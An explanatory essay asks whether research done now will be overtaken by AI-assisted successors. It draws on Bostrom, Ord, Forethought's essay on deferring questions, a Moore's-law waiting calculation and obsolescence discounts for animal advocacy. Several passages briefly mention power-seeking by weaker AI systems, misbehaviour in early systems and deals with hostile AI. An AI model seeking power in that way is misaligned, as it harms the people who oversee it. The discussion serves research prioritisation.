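# Will AI-assisted successors make today's research and institution-building obsolete?

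## The claim that AI-assisted successors will overtake present work

Researchers, lawyers and officials are producing a growing body of safety research, policy designs and forecasts, and founding new institutes, to prepare societies for more capable artificial intelligence. Some people who study the subject suspect that much of this work will soon lose its value because others with better AI systems will redo it faster and better. Suppose a team of five spends this year on a report about how a government should license powerful AI systems. Three years from now, two people with much stronger systems might write an equally good report in a week. If no minister acts on the first report in the meantime, it is hard to say what the team's year of work achieved.

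The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to do most research and much other intellectual work. AI uplift is the increase in research output that people get from AI systems, often stated as a multiple of what they would produce unaided. In the example, two people using AI do in one week what took five people fifty weeks, so 2 person-weeks replace 250 and the uplift is 125-fold. Marginal value is the difference one more unit of work makes, given all the work that others will do. The first licensing report may be careful and correct and still make little difference to the world ten years later, so even excellent work can have almost no marginal value.

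Later work overtakes earlier work when it redoes or surpasses the earlier work so easily that doing it early made little difference. Someone who expects this may prefer to defer, which means leaving a question or task to AI systems or to later people assisted by AI. Much of the literature calls this "punting".

### Why the claim belongs to gradual takeoff

In a gradual takeoff, the AI transition takes years, and weaker systems change research and institutions before much stronger ones arrive. In a fast takeoff, it happens so quickly that people and institutions have little time to use the intermediate systems.

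The claim about successors holds only if there is a period, long enough to work in, when people and institutions survive and have much better tools than today's. The two analysts in the example need AI systems good enough to help them, a week in which to use them, and a government that still issues licences and reads reports. In a fast takeoff, they don't have that week. The ministry either uses the existing report as it stands, or the report and the ministry both become irrelevant. An AI system might write a far better report afterwards, but it would be too late for the decisions it was meant to inform. If no AI transition comes at all, the report ages as policy reports always have.

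Even a slow transition may not leave time for AI systems to help with the important decisions. They might become very good at writing software two or three years before they become any good at weighing policy options, and the decisions could fall in between. So the order in which abilities arrive matters, as well as the overall speed of the transition.

### What an answer is worth if it would have come anyway

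The best-known early statement of the idea is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage of the last chapter headed "Philosophy with a deadline". It opens with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. In *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (Haggstrom, 2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström reproduces the passage and defends it, mostly by separating the joke from the reasoning behind it.

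Bostrom treats a discovery as an act that makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. The discovery's value is the value of having the information sooner, which may be much less than the value of the information itself. If someone else would soon have solved the problem, the first solver has done little for the world, however brilliant the solution. Bostrom allows that getting a result slightly sooner can be very valuable when people use it immediately. If the result is useful only as a basis for further theory, getting it sooner matters only if that theory is both important and urgent.

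Bostrom then brings AI into the argument. He argues that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human), or even a modestly enhanced human mind, would do better than today's thinkers at the fundamental questions of science and philosophy. People could therefore leave some of the "eternal questions" to "hopefully more competent successors" and work instead on making such successors more likely to exist. In a footnote, he qualifies this by suggesting that some of the best minds might move, at the margin, to problems where getting the answer a little sooner makes a difference, not that everyone should give up pure mathematics.

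In 2014 AI safety was the standard example of such a problem. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists it as a question on which earlier answers matter a lot, in contrast to questions in mathematics and philosophy that can wait. The chapter also recommends analysing the strategic situation and building capacity, above all by developing a base of capable supporters and donors who can respond to new information. Bostrom's reasoning thus directed people towards AI safety and strategy. Most of what follows concerns a newer argument that applies the same reasoning to AI safety and strategy themselves.

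Häggström noticed that, oddly, two papers can each be worthless on Bostrom's measure even though together they brought a result forward by years. In his example, two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a well-known mathematical statement, on the same day. He assumes that they worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing to the first, and that without either group the proof would have taken another ten years, though he says that the second assumption is plainly false and the third is speculation. On these assumptions, the two papers together brought the result forward by ten years, but neither one brought it forward by even a day, since the other was there anyway.

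A researcher may add little at the margin because colleagues would have covered her question, even if the field as a whole has achieved a great deal. The claim about AI-assisted successors avoids this mismatch only because it is broader and applies to the whole field. In the licensing example, two analysts working three years later would make all of the field's reports on licensing redundant, not just one team's.

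Other readers objected to the measure itself. A commenter on Häggström's post pointed to the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices that was about a century old when Google used it in its early search ranking. The commenter wrote that finding the theorem fifty years later would not have harmed Google, but that a delay of two hundred years would have mattered, and asked who could have known this in advance. Häggström agreed that this was difficult but replied that people have to set research priorities under uncertainty, as they do everything else. That seems right, but it means that a judgement about what can wait is only as reliable as the guess about when the world will need the answer.

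The passage also drew angry replies on the forum LessWrong, in *Link 2014 Fields Medals and Nevanlinna Prize anounced*. One commenter wrote that progress in mathematics expands what people are able to think at all. Another attacked Bostrom's hope of solving deep questions of ethics by a deadline, arguing that almost nothing is more counterproductive than trying to answer a hard question before anyone has a language for the answer. That argument supports leaving the question until later, but it also supports starting work on the language now.

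### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Bostrom's passage covers the value of an answer, but he says much less there about labour, which can do other things than produce answers. The philosopher Toby Ord takes up labour in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), where he asks when a given hour of work does the most good if the aim is to prevent human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

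He gives one general reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to deal with it. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another part of the AI problem was more critical, that policy mattered more than technical work, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. They couldn't be blamed for failing to foresee this, but by working early they risked this kind of bad luck.

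Against this Ord sets four reasons to start early:

- Course setting. If a movement or a field is heading the wrong way, turning it sooner saves more wasted effort.
- Self-improvement. A person who gets a degree early has longer to use it, and the same goes for an organisation that becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse.
- Growth. Early labour can produce more labour later, through investment, fundraising or recruitment. Ord thinks an extra hour of movement building early on could well yield a hundred extra hours later.
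- Serial depth. Some tasks consist of steps that must follow one another, as the storeys of a skyscraper do, so adding workers at the end cannot make up for a late start.

Ord is least sure about serial depth. The business examples he knows of suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most, and he cannot say how the benefit compares with the effort wasted by working on the wrong problem.

He concludes that building general-purpose resources such as money, influence and committed people should come early, because they can be used for whatever turns out to matter, and that specific research should mostly come late. He guesses that, because of nearsightedness, specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much. If both guesses are comparisons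 with later research, the best use of an hour in 2014 could have been worth a hundred times as much as the worst.

The "less than a tenth" figure calls for some care in debates about AI uplift. Ord reached it by combining the chance of working on the wrong risk, the chance of approaching it the wrong way, the chance that others would have done the work, and the chance that later tools would make it easier. Only the last concerns better research tools, and he gives no separate figure for it. He also lists exceptions: some early research helps people find out whether a risk is credible, or gives a subject the academic standing that draws in many more researchers, and a movement with nothing concrete to show may struggle to raise funds or hold together. In each case he values the early research for its effects on later labour rather than for its findings.

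Ord also expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. Twelve years later, a curator on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do good effectively, featured the forum's copy of the essay, which came from the Global Priorities Project. The curator asked whether the decade had gone as the essay advised, and whether people should have put more into funding, influence, general expertise and the size of the community. One reader thought that others had several times pulled talent and money out of good sources of growth. Nobody there offered an accounting of the decade, and a few comments can't settle so large a question.

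### The just-in-time version

The fullest recent statement of the argument is *Which questions can't we punt?*, written around the start of 2026 by Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, who are associated with the research organisation Forethought. It is addressed to researchers in AI strategy, the study of how AI is likely to develop and what people should do about it, who have more open questions than they have time for. The paper argues that AI uplift and wider human attention will at some point give humanity far more capacity for this work. Research added today could then turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, unless it helps before that point or makes the uplift come sooner or go better. The paper concludes that strategy researchers should prioritise informing the decisions people will have to make in the meantime, even where other questions look more important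 in the end.

They roughly define "the meantime" as an early period that ends a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's level, which allows time for the new capacity to produce results. They guess that this is about five years away, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15 years, and describe the estimate as eyeballed. The range is wide enough to change the advice, because a project that takes three years to pay off would be far too late if the period ends in 1.5 years but well in time if it lasts 15.

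They acknowledge that their argument depends on gradual takeoff. They assume some continuity in AI progress, so that small transformations tend to come before the corresponding big ones, and they say the early period comes before superintelligence except in "very hard takeoff worlds". They also say they do not know the order in which abilities will arrive. If skill at strategic research comes late, a great deal may happen during the early period, and today's researchers will be responsible for more of it.

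What they want people to work on now falls into five clusters:

- the early period itself, including how the technology and the industry will develop and which institutions will keep mattering;
- challenges that may arrive early, such as power-seeking by systems well short of superintelligence, biological risks, and the failure of checks and balances as AI takes a larger role;
- what a good position at the end of the early period would look like, and which earlier actions will be hard to reverse;
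- the levers available, for instance which kinds of work to automate first and how to protect people's collective ability to reason;
- foundational questions about what AI systems are and how to think about the risks.

For later-stage subjects they reverse the usual burden of proof. A researcher should assume that a question can wait and take it up only given an active reason to think it timely. That a subject is important and neglected is no longer reason enough. They do not write off whole fields, however. Within each one they separate the questions to postpone from those worth some effort now:

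| Field | Postpone | Worth some work now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal regimes for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker systems; what legal systems do at present and whether people will still need it |
| Safety of superintelligent systems | Plans that imagine superintelligence arriving in a world otherwise like ours | Misbehaviour in earlier systems; better concepts; the pressures that decide which systems companies build |
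| Coups | Direct defences against coups that only strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term concentration of power; coalitions and precedents that bear on later risks |
| Space governance | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Concepts, coalitions and a little scoping |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would lead a hostile system to accept a deal | Whether systems able to make deals will appear early enough to matter |
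| AI welfare | How companies should respond to different kinds of self-report from AI systems | When systems might come to matter morally; provisional measures; which trends will be hard to undo |
| Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can reason about each other) | Most detailed arguments about it | Conceptual foundations; cases in which it might matter early |

The right-hand column is longer than a reader might expect from the slogan, and much of it consists of concepts, timing questions, coalitions and precedents. The authors include concepts because AI systems may learn to do strategic research within a given set of concepts before they learn to devise good new ones. If so, better concepts made now would help people get more out of a large supply of uneven machine labour. Their example is how entities of vastly different scales could relate to one another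 in healthy ways. Nobody may need the answer until late, but reaching it could take a long sequence of theoretical steps, so Ord's point about serial depth applies here too.

They also recommend a low-effort first-pass answer even to questions that look safe to defer, partly in case that judgement is wrong. And they note that there is always a case for waiting, because even deep into an intelligence explosion, when AI systems are rapidly improving AI systems, further delay will still bring more and better research labour. If the prospect of better successors were the only consideration, it would justify postponing every question for ever. A question has to be answered now only if somebody must make a decision by a certain date, so the just-in-time argument is only as strong as people's knowledge of those dates.

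The shorter timeline also weakens Ord's reasons for early work. If recruitment compounds at 20 per cent a year, an illustrative rate within the double-digit growth he thought possible for a while, one hour of work becomes about 95 hours over 25 years, close to his hundred. Over five years it becomes about two and a half. Degrees and reorganisations also have less time to produce benefits. The just-in-time essay's date therefore weakens Ord's case for building capacity now, which is a problem for anyone who cites both. Course setting is less affected, because a field that may have only five years can still spend all of them on the wrong work.

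One reservation is that humans should perhaps answer some questions themselves. Hadshar, in *What would adults in the room know about AI risk*, separates such questions from those that AI systems can answer well and safely. Haggstrom had considered a similar idea about mathematics, that its value might lie in ordinary humans doing the thinking. He rejected it as arbitrary and human-chauvinist, though he admitted that games between chess programs thrill him far less than games between grandmasters. The idea that humans should do the thinking themselves is more plausible for writing a constitution than for proving a theorem. But it is mainly a reason not to hand a question over to AI systems, and a weaker reason not to leave it to people who will have better systems to help them.

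### The argument in four premises

The claim comes apart into four premises, and a person can accept some and reject others.

1. Far more research capacity is coming. This is false if AI uplift levels off, or if it stays large only in fields where a machine can check the answer.
2. People will spend that capacity on the same questions. This is false if those who control the strongest systems use them for other things, and those who care about the questions cannot get access.
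3. The capacity will arrive before anyone needs the answers. This is false wherever a decision falls due first, or where people need years to absorb an answer before they can act on it.
4. The capacity, and what people achieve with it, will not depend on what is done now. This is false if successors work faster, or ask better questions, because of the training, data, concepts or institutions that present work leaves them.

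If all four premises hold for a piece of work, and if its value lies in how much sooner people have the result, as Bostrom proposed, then its marginal value is small. The premises won't hold for all present work, so the conclusion is only that most of it has little marginal value. How small the value is depends on how likely each premise is, and a comment under the just-in-time essay offers a simple numerical model of that.

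Among Ord's reasons for early labour, self-improvement and growth count against premise 4 because they make later capacity depend on present effort. Course setting does too, and it counts against premise 3 when the choice of direction cannot wait. Serial depth counts against premise 3 even if capacity grows a thousandfold, because the extra workers arrive together and the steps must still be done in order. Nearsightedness, by contrast, favours waiting even if AI uplift never comes, so someone could reject premise 1 outright and still defer a good deal of work.

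The argument can fail for the licensing report in more than one way. If parliament votes on a licensing bill next spring, the two analysts will be two years too late, and premise 3 is false. If parliament votes in four years, premise 3 may well hold, but the five authors might have spent their year interviewing inspectors who have since retired, and the analysts would have to work from the interview notes. The analysts could then easily replace the report's conclusions but not the interviews, so premise 4 would be true of only part of the year's work.

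## When it pays to wait for faster research

Astronomers faced a simpler version of this choice in the 1990s. Computers were improving so quickly that a long calculation started immediately could finish later than the same one started a year later on a newer machine. In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when to start a calculation and when to put it off, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. The paper is partly a joke (according to a footnote, it took two days to write), but the mathematics is correct and applies to any work whose tools keep getting faster.

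### A machine nobody can upgrade

"The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations" uses the version of Moore's law in which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. It considers a team that can buy only one computer and must run a whole calculation on it. If the calculation would take 40 months on current hardware, the team can start now or wait two years, buy a newer machine and finish at about the same time, because the calculation would then take only about 16 months.

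Let T be the time a job would take at today's speed, D the time in which speed doubles, and t the time the team waits before starting. The job then takes T·2^(−t/D), so it ends at

t + T·2^(−t/D).

Each extra month of waiting delays the start by a month but shortens the job. When the doubling time D is 18 months, a month of progress shortens a job by about 3.8 per cent, which is one month if the job takes 26 months. For any shorter job, waiting a month saves less than a month. In general, a team finishes earliest by starting at once if the job would take less than D/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times, at today's speed. If the job would take a longer time T, the best wait is (D/ln 2)·ln(T·ln 2/D). With D at 18 months, this means the team starts when progress has shortened the job to 26 months, however long it was originally.

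Waiting saves little time on jobs just above the threshold. In the paper's example, a calculation that would take 41.2 months finishes 3.25 months earlier if the team waits a year to start. Gottbrath and colleagues also read from their graph that a ten-month wait finishes a 40-month job five months earlier, but their own formula gives a gain of a little under three months. The gains are much larger for long jobs. A ten-year calculation finishes soonest if the team waits about three years and four months, and it then takes about five and a half years in total, including the wait.

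*Computational Asteroseismology*, a 2001 study of how to learn about stars from their oscillations, cites the 26-month rule while discussing a parallel computer built for the project. Soon after the builders finished it, processor speeds had quadrupled, and a new machine with only 16 processors could have matched it. The builders saw "no shame in this". The old machine had already let them use a search method that nobody could have run for this purpose without it.

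All of this assumes the speed-up arrives on schedule. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation, gives the same formula but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If a team waits two years for a faster machine that never comes, it loses that time. A researcher who defers a project because she expects AI uplift to keep doubling takes the same risk.

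Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied similar reasoning to spaceships. Travellers who set out for Barnard's Star, six light years away, may find that people who left later in faster ships have settled there first. If everyone expects this, nobody leaves, which Kennedy calls an incentive trap. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his answer that, with growth of about 1.4 per cent a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, when the journey will take 145 years. If travel speed grows exponentially, as computing speed does in the formula above, this wait and journey time imply that speed doubles about once a century and that a ship leaving today would take more than 11,000 years to arrive.

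Kennedy's travellers are in the same position as a team that can buy only one computer. Once they leave, their technology stays static and their resources dwindle, as Kennedy (2013) later summarised it. He also thought that people could wait too long. In a passage quoted on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, he argues that travellers would be wrong to delay in the hope of a breakthrough, because a discovery in one field is unlikely to change the overall growth rate much. His calculation therefore gives a date for leaving as well as a reason to wait, whereas people who defer research to better AI systems seldom say when they would stop waiting.

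There may also be a limit on how fast anyone can go. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) considers whether to launch light-driven sails that could reach the Alpha Centauri system in 20 years, or wait a few years for faster ones. Alpha Centauri is about 4.4 light years away and nothing travels faster than light, so a later craft could shorten the trip by at most about 15.6 years. If it launched after a longer wait than that, it would arrive later than the first sails. Research projects can have a similar limit if part of the work takes the same time whatever tools people have.

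### Tools that improve during the work

Unlike the travellers, most researchers who use AI systems can switch to a better system halfway through a project, which changes the result a good deal.

Suppose a project would take a researcher five years at today's speed, and AI doubles her speed every year. If she had to keep the tools she started with, she would finish soonest by waiting 1.79 years before starting, and she would be done after 3.24 years instead of five. If she instead starts at once and upgrades as better systems appear, after x years she has done as much as she could do in (2^x − 1)/ln 2 years at today's speed. That reaches five after 2.16 years, more than a year sooner than is possible with fixed tools. If she waits 1.79 years and then upgrades as she goes, she finishes after 2.79 years, but she works for only 1.0 year instead of 2.16.

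| Years waited | Finish with fixed tools | Finish with upgrades | Years worked with upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.45 | 1.45 |
| 1.79 | 3.24 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 3.52 | 0.52 |

With upgrades, waiting always delays the result, because any work she does in the meantime is work she won't have to do later. But waiting 1.79 years delays the result by only 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, and saves her 1.16 years of labour. Whether she should wait therefore depends on what else she could do with that labour.

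This saving can be smaller than it looks. Suppose she has another project of the same size, and AI speeds up both equally. She will finish both in just under three years whichever she does first, because the total work and her speed at each moment are the same. The order only determines which result comes earlier. If neither is more urgent, she gains nothing by deferring one of them.

The order matters much more if AI speeds up one project but not the other. Suppose the other project is two years of interviews that no tool can shorten. If she does the interviews last, she finishes everything after 4.16 years. If she does them first, she finishes after 2.90 years, because her tools are four times faster by the time she turns to the original project. So it makes sense to put a project off when another is due sooner or will gain less from better AI. In the licensing report example, both reasons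 would favour starting with interviews of inspectors who are about to retire.

A commenter on the Forethought essay about deferring questions made a related point. Strategy research is about as purely cognitive as work can be, but other preparation, such as biological monitoring and defences, has built-in delays. Leaving that preparation until later can be risky, especially if events are moving quickly by then.

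The calculation also assumes that upgrading is free and that old work remains usable. A researcher who has classified a thousand interview transcripts with one AI system may have to reclassify them with the next to make the results comparable. If none of her work carried over, she would be in the same position as the astronomers with a single computer. Most projects can probably reuse some, but not all, of their old work, which makes waiting more attractive than the third column of the table suggests.

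### The chance that help arrives in time

So far this section has assumed that the speed-up is certain. In a comment on *Which questions can't we punt?*, Ord gives a numerical model that includes the possibility that it doesn't come in time. He argues there for deferring less than he recommended in his 2014 essay on the timing of labour, which gave reasons to leave specific research until late.

He accepts that the essay's argument works if people know for certain which topics will receive more than 100 times as much work as they could do now, before anyone needs the results. He then supposes that this has only a 50 per cent chance of happening for some topic, and that otherwise nobody does any appreciable extra work. In the second case an hour of work today is worth as much as it seemed to be before anyone thought about AI. In the first it is worth less than a hundredth of that, because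 he assumes that the value of an extra hour falls in proportion to the total work on the topic. If p is the probability of the extra work and k is how many times larger it makes the total, then work done now keeps this fraction of its apparent value:

(1 − p) + p/k.

For p = 0.5 and k = 100, this is 0.505, so the value is about half. For p = 0.9, it is 0.109, or about a ninth, which Ord rounds to a tenth.

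| Chance of timely help (p) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.109 | 0.101 |
| 0.99 | 0.109 | 0.020 | 0.011 |

The fraction can never fall below 1 − p. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of timely help should hardly change their plans if they come to expect the later work to be a thousand times larger instead of a hundred, but they should if they become 99 per cent confident. Forecasts of whether AI uplift will reach a particular topic before a particular decision are therefore more useful here than forecasts of how large the uplift will become.

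Ord concludes that the prospect of later help is an important factor in choosing what to work on, but that it can't rule a project out by itself. People differ greatly in how much they can contribute to different topics, and he thinks it fairly common for the best project in one category to be more than twice as good as the best in another. If p is 0.5, a researcher whose late-stage project looks three times as valuable as her alternative should keep it. If p is 0.9, the project would have to look about nine times as valuable for her to keep it.

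He then asks how a field should divide its effort. He assumes logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of the total work on a topic adds the same benefit. Equally important topics should then get effort roughly in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the chance of timely help. If 100 researchers covered three such topics, with p at 0, 0.5 and 0.9, about 63 would work on the first, 31 on the second and 6 on the third. The essay had allowed for a quick first-pass answer to questions that can probably wait. Ord thinks the mathematics justifies more work than that, particularly on topics that seem more important or easier to make progress on.

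That conclusion depends a good deal on the logarithm, which makes the first hours on an untouched topic extremely valuable, so every topic gets at least some work. Six people might clarify the main concepts in space governance, but if the topic needed a complete draft treaty and they could write only a tenth of one, their effort might be wasted. In such cases it would be better to give a few topics enough people to finish and leave the others alone.

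Ord himself points out another weakness, which is that he treats help as either absent or overwhelming. He isn't sure how best to relax this assumption, but one way that keeps his others is to average 1/k over several possible values of k. If the total is equally likely to stay the same, grow tenfold or grow a hundredfold, work done now keeps about 37 per cent of its apparent value, and nine-tenths of that comes from the case without extra help. So the simplification may not distort the result much. A more serious worry is that he treats present and later work as interchangeable. If human understanding instead multiplies what AI research yields, the p/k term would be too small.

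### Whether anyone can be more than 90 per cent sure

Ord thinks it is hard to justify a p above 0.9, citing poor access to the best systems, early deadlines, and AI systems that master engineering well before philosophy. The rapid progress may also take place inside one company that doesn't study the question.

He doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are, but even small probabilities would bring p below 0.9. If lack of access, an early deadline and uneven abilities each had an independent 5 per cent chance of preventing timely help, p would be about 0.86. For p to reach 0.9 with three equal chances, each would have to be below about 3.5 per cent.

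Cotton-Barratt, one of the essay's three authors, replied that he agreed with the mathematics but doubted that 0.9 was so hard to exceed. If something like a technological singularity occurs, he expects enormous progress in many directions, and he expects some of the things people eventually want to do to be far harder than others. He thinks it can be a safe bet that somebody will have done a useful piece of analysis by the time it has become very easy, even if nobody does it as soon as it becomes possible. He compares this to people before the industrial revolution, who could reasonably have predicted that capacity for thinking about space strategy would grow greatly before anyone went to the Moon.

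The analogy is convincing for problems that cannot arise until people have most of what they need to solve them, and dividing up distant galaxies is probably one. The analogy is weaker for a problem that a company could cause through engineering alone, because Ord expects AI systems to advance first in engineering. He granted in his answer that people could reach such high confidence "for some things, but not that many". The two disagree about how many topics resemble the Moon landing, and each topic needs its own estimate.

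They also start from different pictures of the future. Cotton-Barratt said that his default is a world in which strategic capacity improves in time, and that he then considers departures from it. He thinks this is reasonable because tools for strategic thinking are obvious things to build and many people will want them. He would commit part of the field's effort, but not all of it, to plans that assume this improvement. Ord gives this scenario less weight from the start.

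Cotton-Barratt also objects to simply marking down a topic's value. If later systems would probably answer a question, work on it now matters almost entirely in the worlds where they don't. He would therefore assume that no AI help comes and estimate a person's leverage in that world, or how much an hour of work would change the outcome. If an hour achieves L times as much there as the ordinary estimate suggests, the fraction becomes (1 − p)·L + p/k. At p = 0.9 and k = 100, L = 3 raises the fraction from 0.109 to 0.309, and L = 0.5 lowers it to 0.059. An error in L can therefore matter as much as a large error in p.

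He is unsure whether extra work would achieve more in worlds with timely help or in worlds without it. The worlds without it look significantly worse to him, but that might mean either that extra work is badly needed there or that it has little chance of succeeding. He also points to a third kind of work, making timely help more likely. If the world with help is much better than the world without it, raising p by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of the difference between them, which might be more than anyone could gain by working on the topic directly.

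Ord replied that conditioning on a world without AI help is technically correct. He thinks this is easy within a project, where a researcher can work as though no AI analysis will arrive in time, but harder when choosing between topics. He also agreed that influencing whether the analysis happens could be important.

Conditioning can change what a researcher writes as well as how much she writes. The licensing report is most useful if the two AI-assisted analysts never replace it, so what it covers should depend on why that might happen. If AI systems are good at engineering and poor at judgement, ministers will have to regulate powerful systems without good AI advice. If only the companies have the best systems, ministers may first need a way to get independent analysis.

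### A yearly discount for a changed world

Work can also become useless without anyone redoing it, if the ministry it was meant for closes or the industry it describes disappears. Vaintrob and Ben West discussed this in a 2025 review for Anima International, an animal-welfare organisation that had asked how transformative AI should affect animal advocates. They both know AI better than animal advocacy, spent two or three days on the review, and describe it as research notes with best guesses.

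They recommend an obsolescence discount, which reduces a project's expected benefit for each year until it is due, to account for the chance that change will have made the project irrelevant by then. The simplest version is a flat 10 per cent a year. At that rate, a benefit due in two years keeps 81 per cent of its value, one due in ten years keeps 35 per cent, and the value halves every 6.6 years.

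At the same rate, the researcher who delayed her project by 0.63 years while her tools improved would lose about 6.5 per cent of its expected benefit. She should wait only if the labour she saves can do enough good elsewhere to outweigh that loss.

Vaintrob and West applied the idea to an existing estimate of how much good Anima International's Polish branch does by persuading companies to make animal-welfare pledges. That estimate, *Cost effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, uses a curve for the probability that such pledges are still relevant after a given number of years, with a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West's own curve, which very roughly allows for deeper transformations, has a median of 9 years. They call their curve oversimplified and do not strongly endorse it, but they feel fairly strongly that some such discount is worth applying.

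Their curve falls more slowly than the flat rate, at least on average in the early years. It leaves half the benefit after nine years, an average loss of about 7.4 per cent a year, while a flat 10 per cent would leave 39 per cent. The original curve falls by an average of about 1.9 per cent a year up to its median. If a pledge did the same amount of good every year and these rates stayed constant, replacing the original curve with theirs would remove about three-quarters of the pledge's expected benefit.

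In the discussion below the Polish estimate, its author was concerned with more ordinary ways that a success could be lost. He wrote that he had not considered that Poland might ban fur farming and then lift the ban, and that he was much more worried that production would move to other countries. He could imagine the European Union reversing a ban on cages, but he didn't expect that to change his estimate much. Politicians and companies can reverse decisions even if the world otherwise stays the same, but the larger discount is for the chance that the world changes in other ways.

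Vaintrob and West's main example is a promise by McDonald's to use only cage-free eggs. They find it extremely unclear whether the company would keep this promise after AI has transformed the economy and human labour has lost its economic value. McDonald's might no longer exist, and people might no longer use cages or even eggs. They therefore propose that advocates count a project's effects after such a shift as close to zero unless they have a specific and convincing reason to expect them to last. An advocate who believes that McDonald's will keep its promise for ten years should count only the suffering it prevents in those ten years.

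A commenter thought "close to zero" went too far and listed six possibilities for 2050. In the first three, the promise would be irrelevant because no physical humans remained, people ate entirely different food, or they ate similar food but no longer wanted McDonald's. In the other three, McDonald's might survive a radical transformation, advanced AI might change life only about as much as the internet did, or advanced AI might not arrive at all. The commenter didn't find the first three obviously more likely than the others.

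The last two cases don't count against the rule, because the shift hasn't happened in either. A yearly discount already allows for them, and West agreed that the promise should not receive a massive discount if AI turned out like the internet. The case that could count against the rule is the one in which everything else changes but McDonald's survives. Another commenter said that case should be taken seriously because most of today's adults would still be alive ten years after advanced AI arrived, and people's habits and values change slowly, mostly as one generation replaces another.

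West replied that even if McDonald's survived, it might drop the promise. He wrote that companies already treat a rise of about 40 per cent in egg prices as a good enough excuse, and that an upended world order would be a better one. He also expected that anyone able to run McDonald's without human workers would soon find something more profitable than battery cages, perhaps something even crueller. Another commenter said people might become so rich that they would pay for cage-free eggs anyway, in which case the promise would be kept but would make no difference.

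These replies show that nobody should assume the promise will keep its full value, but not that its value is close to zero. Its value depends on how likely McDonald's is to survive and keep its word, and on whether the promise would still matter. Giving this a small probability would be more accurate than giving it zero, though for an egg pledge the difference is unlikely to change many decisions.

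The discount's practical effect depends on when people expect the shift. Vaintrob and West expect little about the world to be as it is today by about 2035, although they allow some chance that 2050 will differ from the present no more than 1990 does. As a simple rule, they suggest ignoring benefits that arrive after more than ten years. One commenter applied cut-offs to the Shrimp Welfare Project, which supplies equipment for stunning shrimp before slaughter. He estimated that a stunner starts working about 1.58 years after a donation. Compared with an earlier estimate that counted ten years of use, a cut-off ten years after the donation left 84 per cent of the benefit, and a five-year cut-off left 34 per cent. The other invertebrate-welfare work he recommended was research, which he thought would take much longer to help any animals, so he would no longer recommend it under either cut-off.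 But his own median estimate was 20 years until AI could automate all remote work, and he preferred a discount of about 3 per cent a year.

Vaintrob and West still want advocates to consider the world after the shift, by looking for decisions that could last through it. Their example is a rule requiring the US Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products. If AI systems kept enforcing such a rule, animal farming could keep earning money after people had stopped eating meat. They think parts of American law are unusually likely to survive, so preventing a rule of this kind could do good for a long time. But they had found no concrete opportunity to do so, and recommended more research before anyone spends much money.

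Vaintrob and West are less sure about training AI systems to care more about animals. The effects could last if developers copy today's training guidelines into later systems or use present models to produce training data for future ones, but new training methods could just as easily wipe them out. Vaintrob and West reject the argument, made by some advocates, that the future may contain so many animals that even a tiny chance of influencing it is worth taking. They argue that without a specific reason to expect a good effect, the effort could as easily do harm.

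Even a well-meant rule may do more harm if it is permanent. When a reader asked how animal-friendly values could harm animals, West mentioned the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which forbids modifying any being's genetic structure in a way that threatens its healthy functioning. He guessed that making this rule permanent would be a mistake, because it could stop people from modifying farmed animals to feel less pain.

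## How much research AI systems can already redo

Medical researchers have measured how quickly research goes out of date when no AI is involved. They usually study systematic reviews, which gather every trial of a treatment that meets stated criteria and often use meta-analysis to pool the results into one estimate. Each review answers a fixed question with the evidence available on a known date, so anyone can repeat the search a few years later and see whether the answer has changed.

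### How reviews age without AI

A 2007 study by Shojania and colleagues found that 7 per cent of reviews showed signs of being out of date when they were published, according to *Assessment of publication time in Campbell systematic reviews*, a plan for a later study of publishing delays. Reviews go out of date faster in busy fields. *Systematic online living evidence summaries*, an article about tools for keeping reviews current, cites an estimate that the median review in such a field stays up to date for just under three years. The article also reports that repeating the search for a three-year-old review of animal models of nerve pain turned up 11,000 new publications to screen.

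An out-of-date review is often still right, though. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, an international organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. By June 2017, authors had updated 293 (43 per cent). Of these, 204 had a meta-analysis of the main outcome, and 111 of those updates added no new trials to it. The conclusion changed in only eight. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, a study of Cochrane's reviews on pregnancy and childbirth, cites earlier work in which 3 to 9 per cent of updates changed the results and conclusions.

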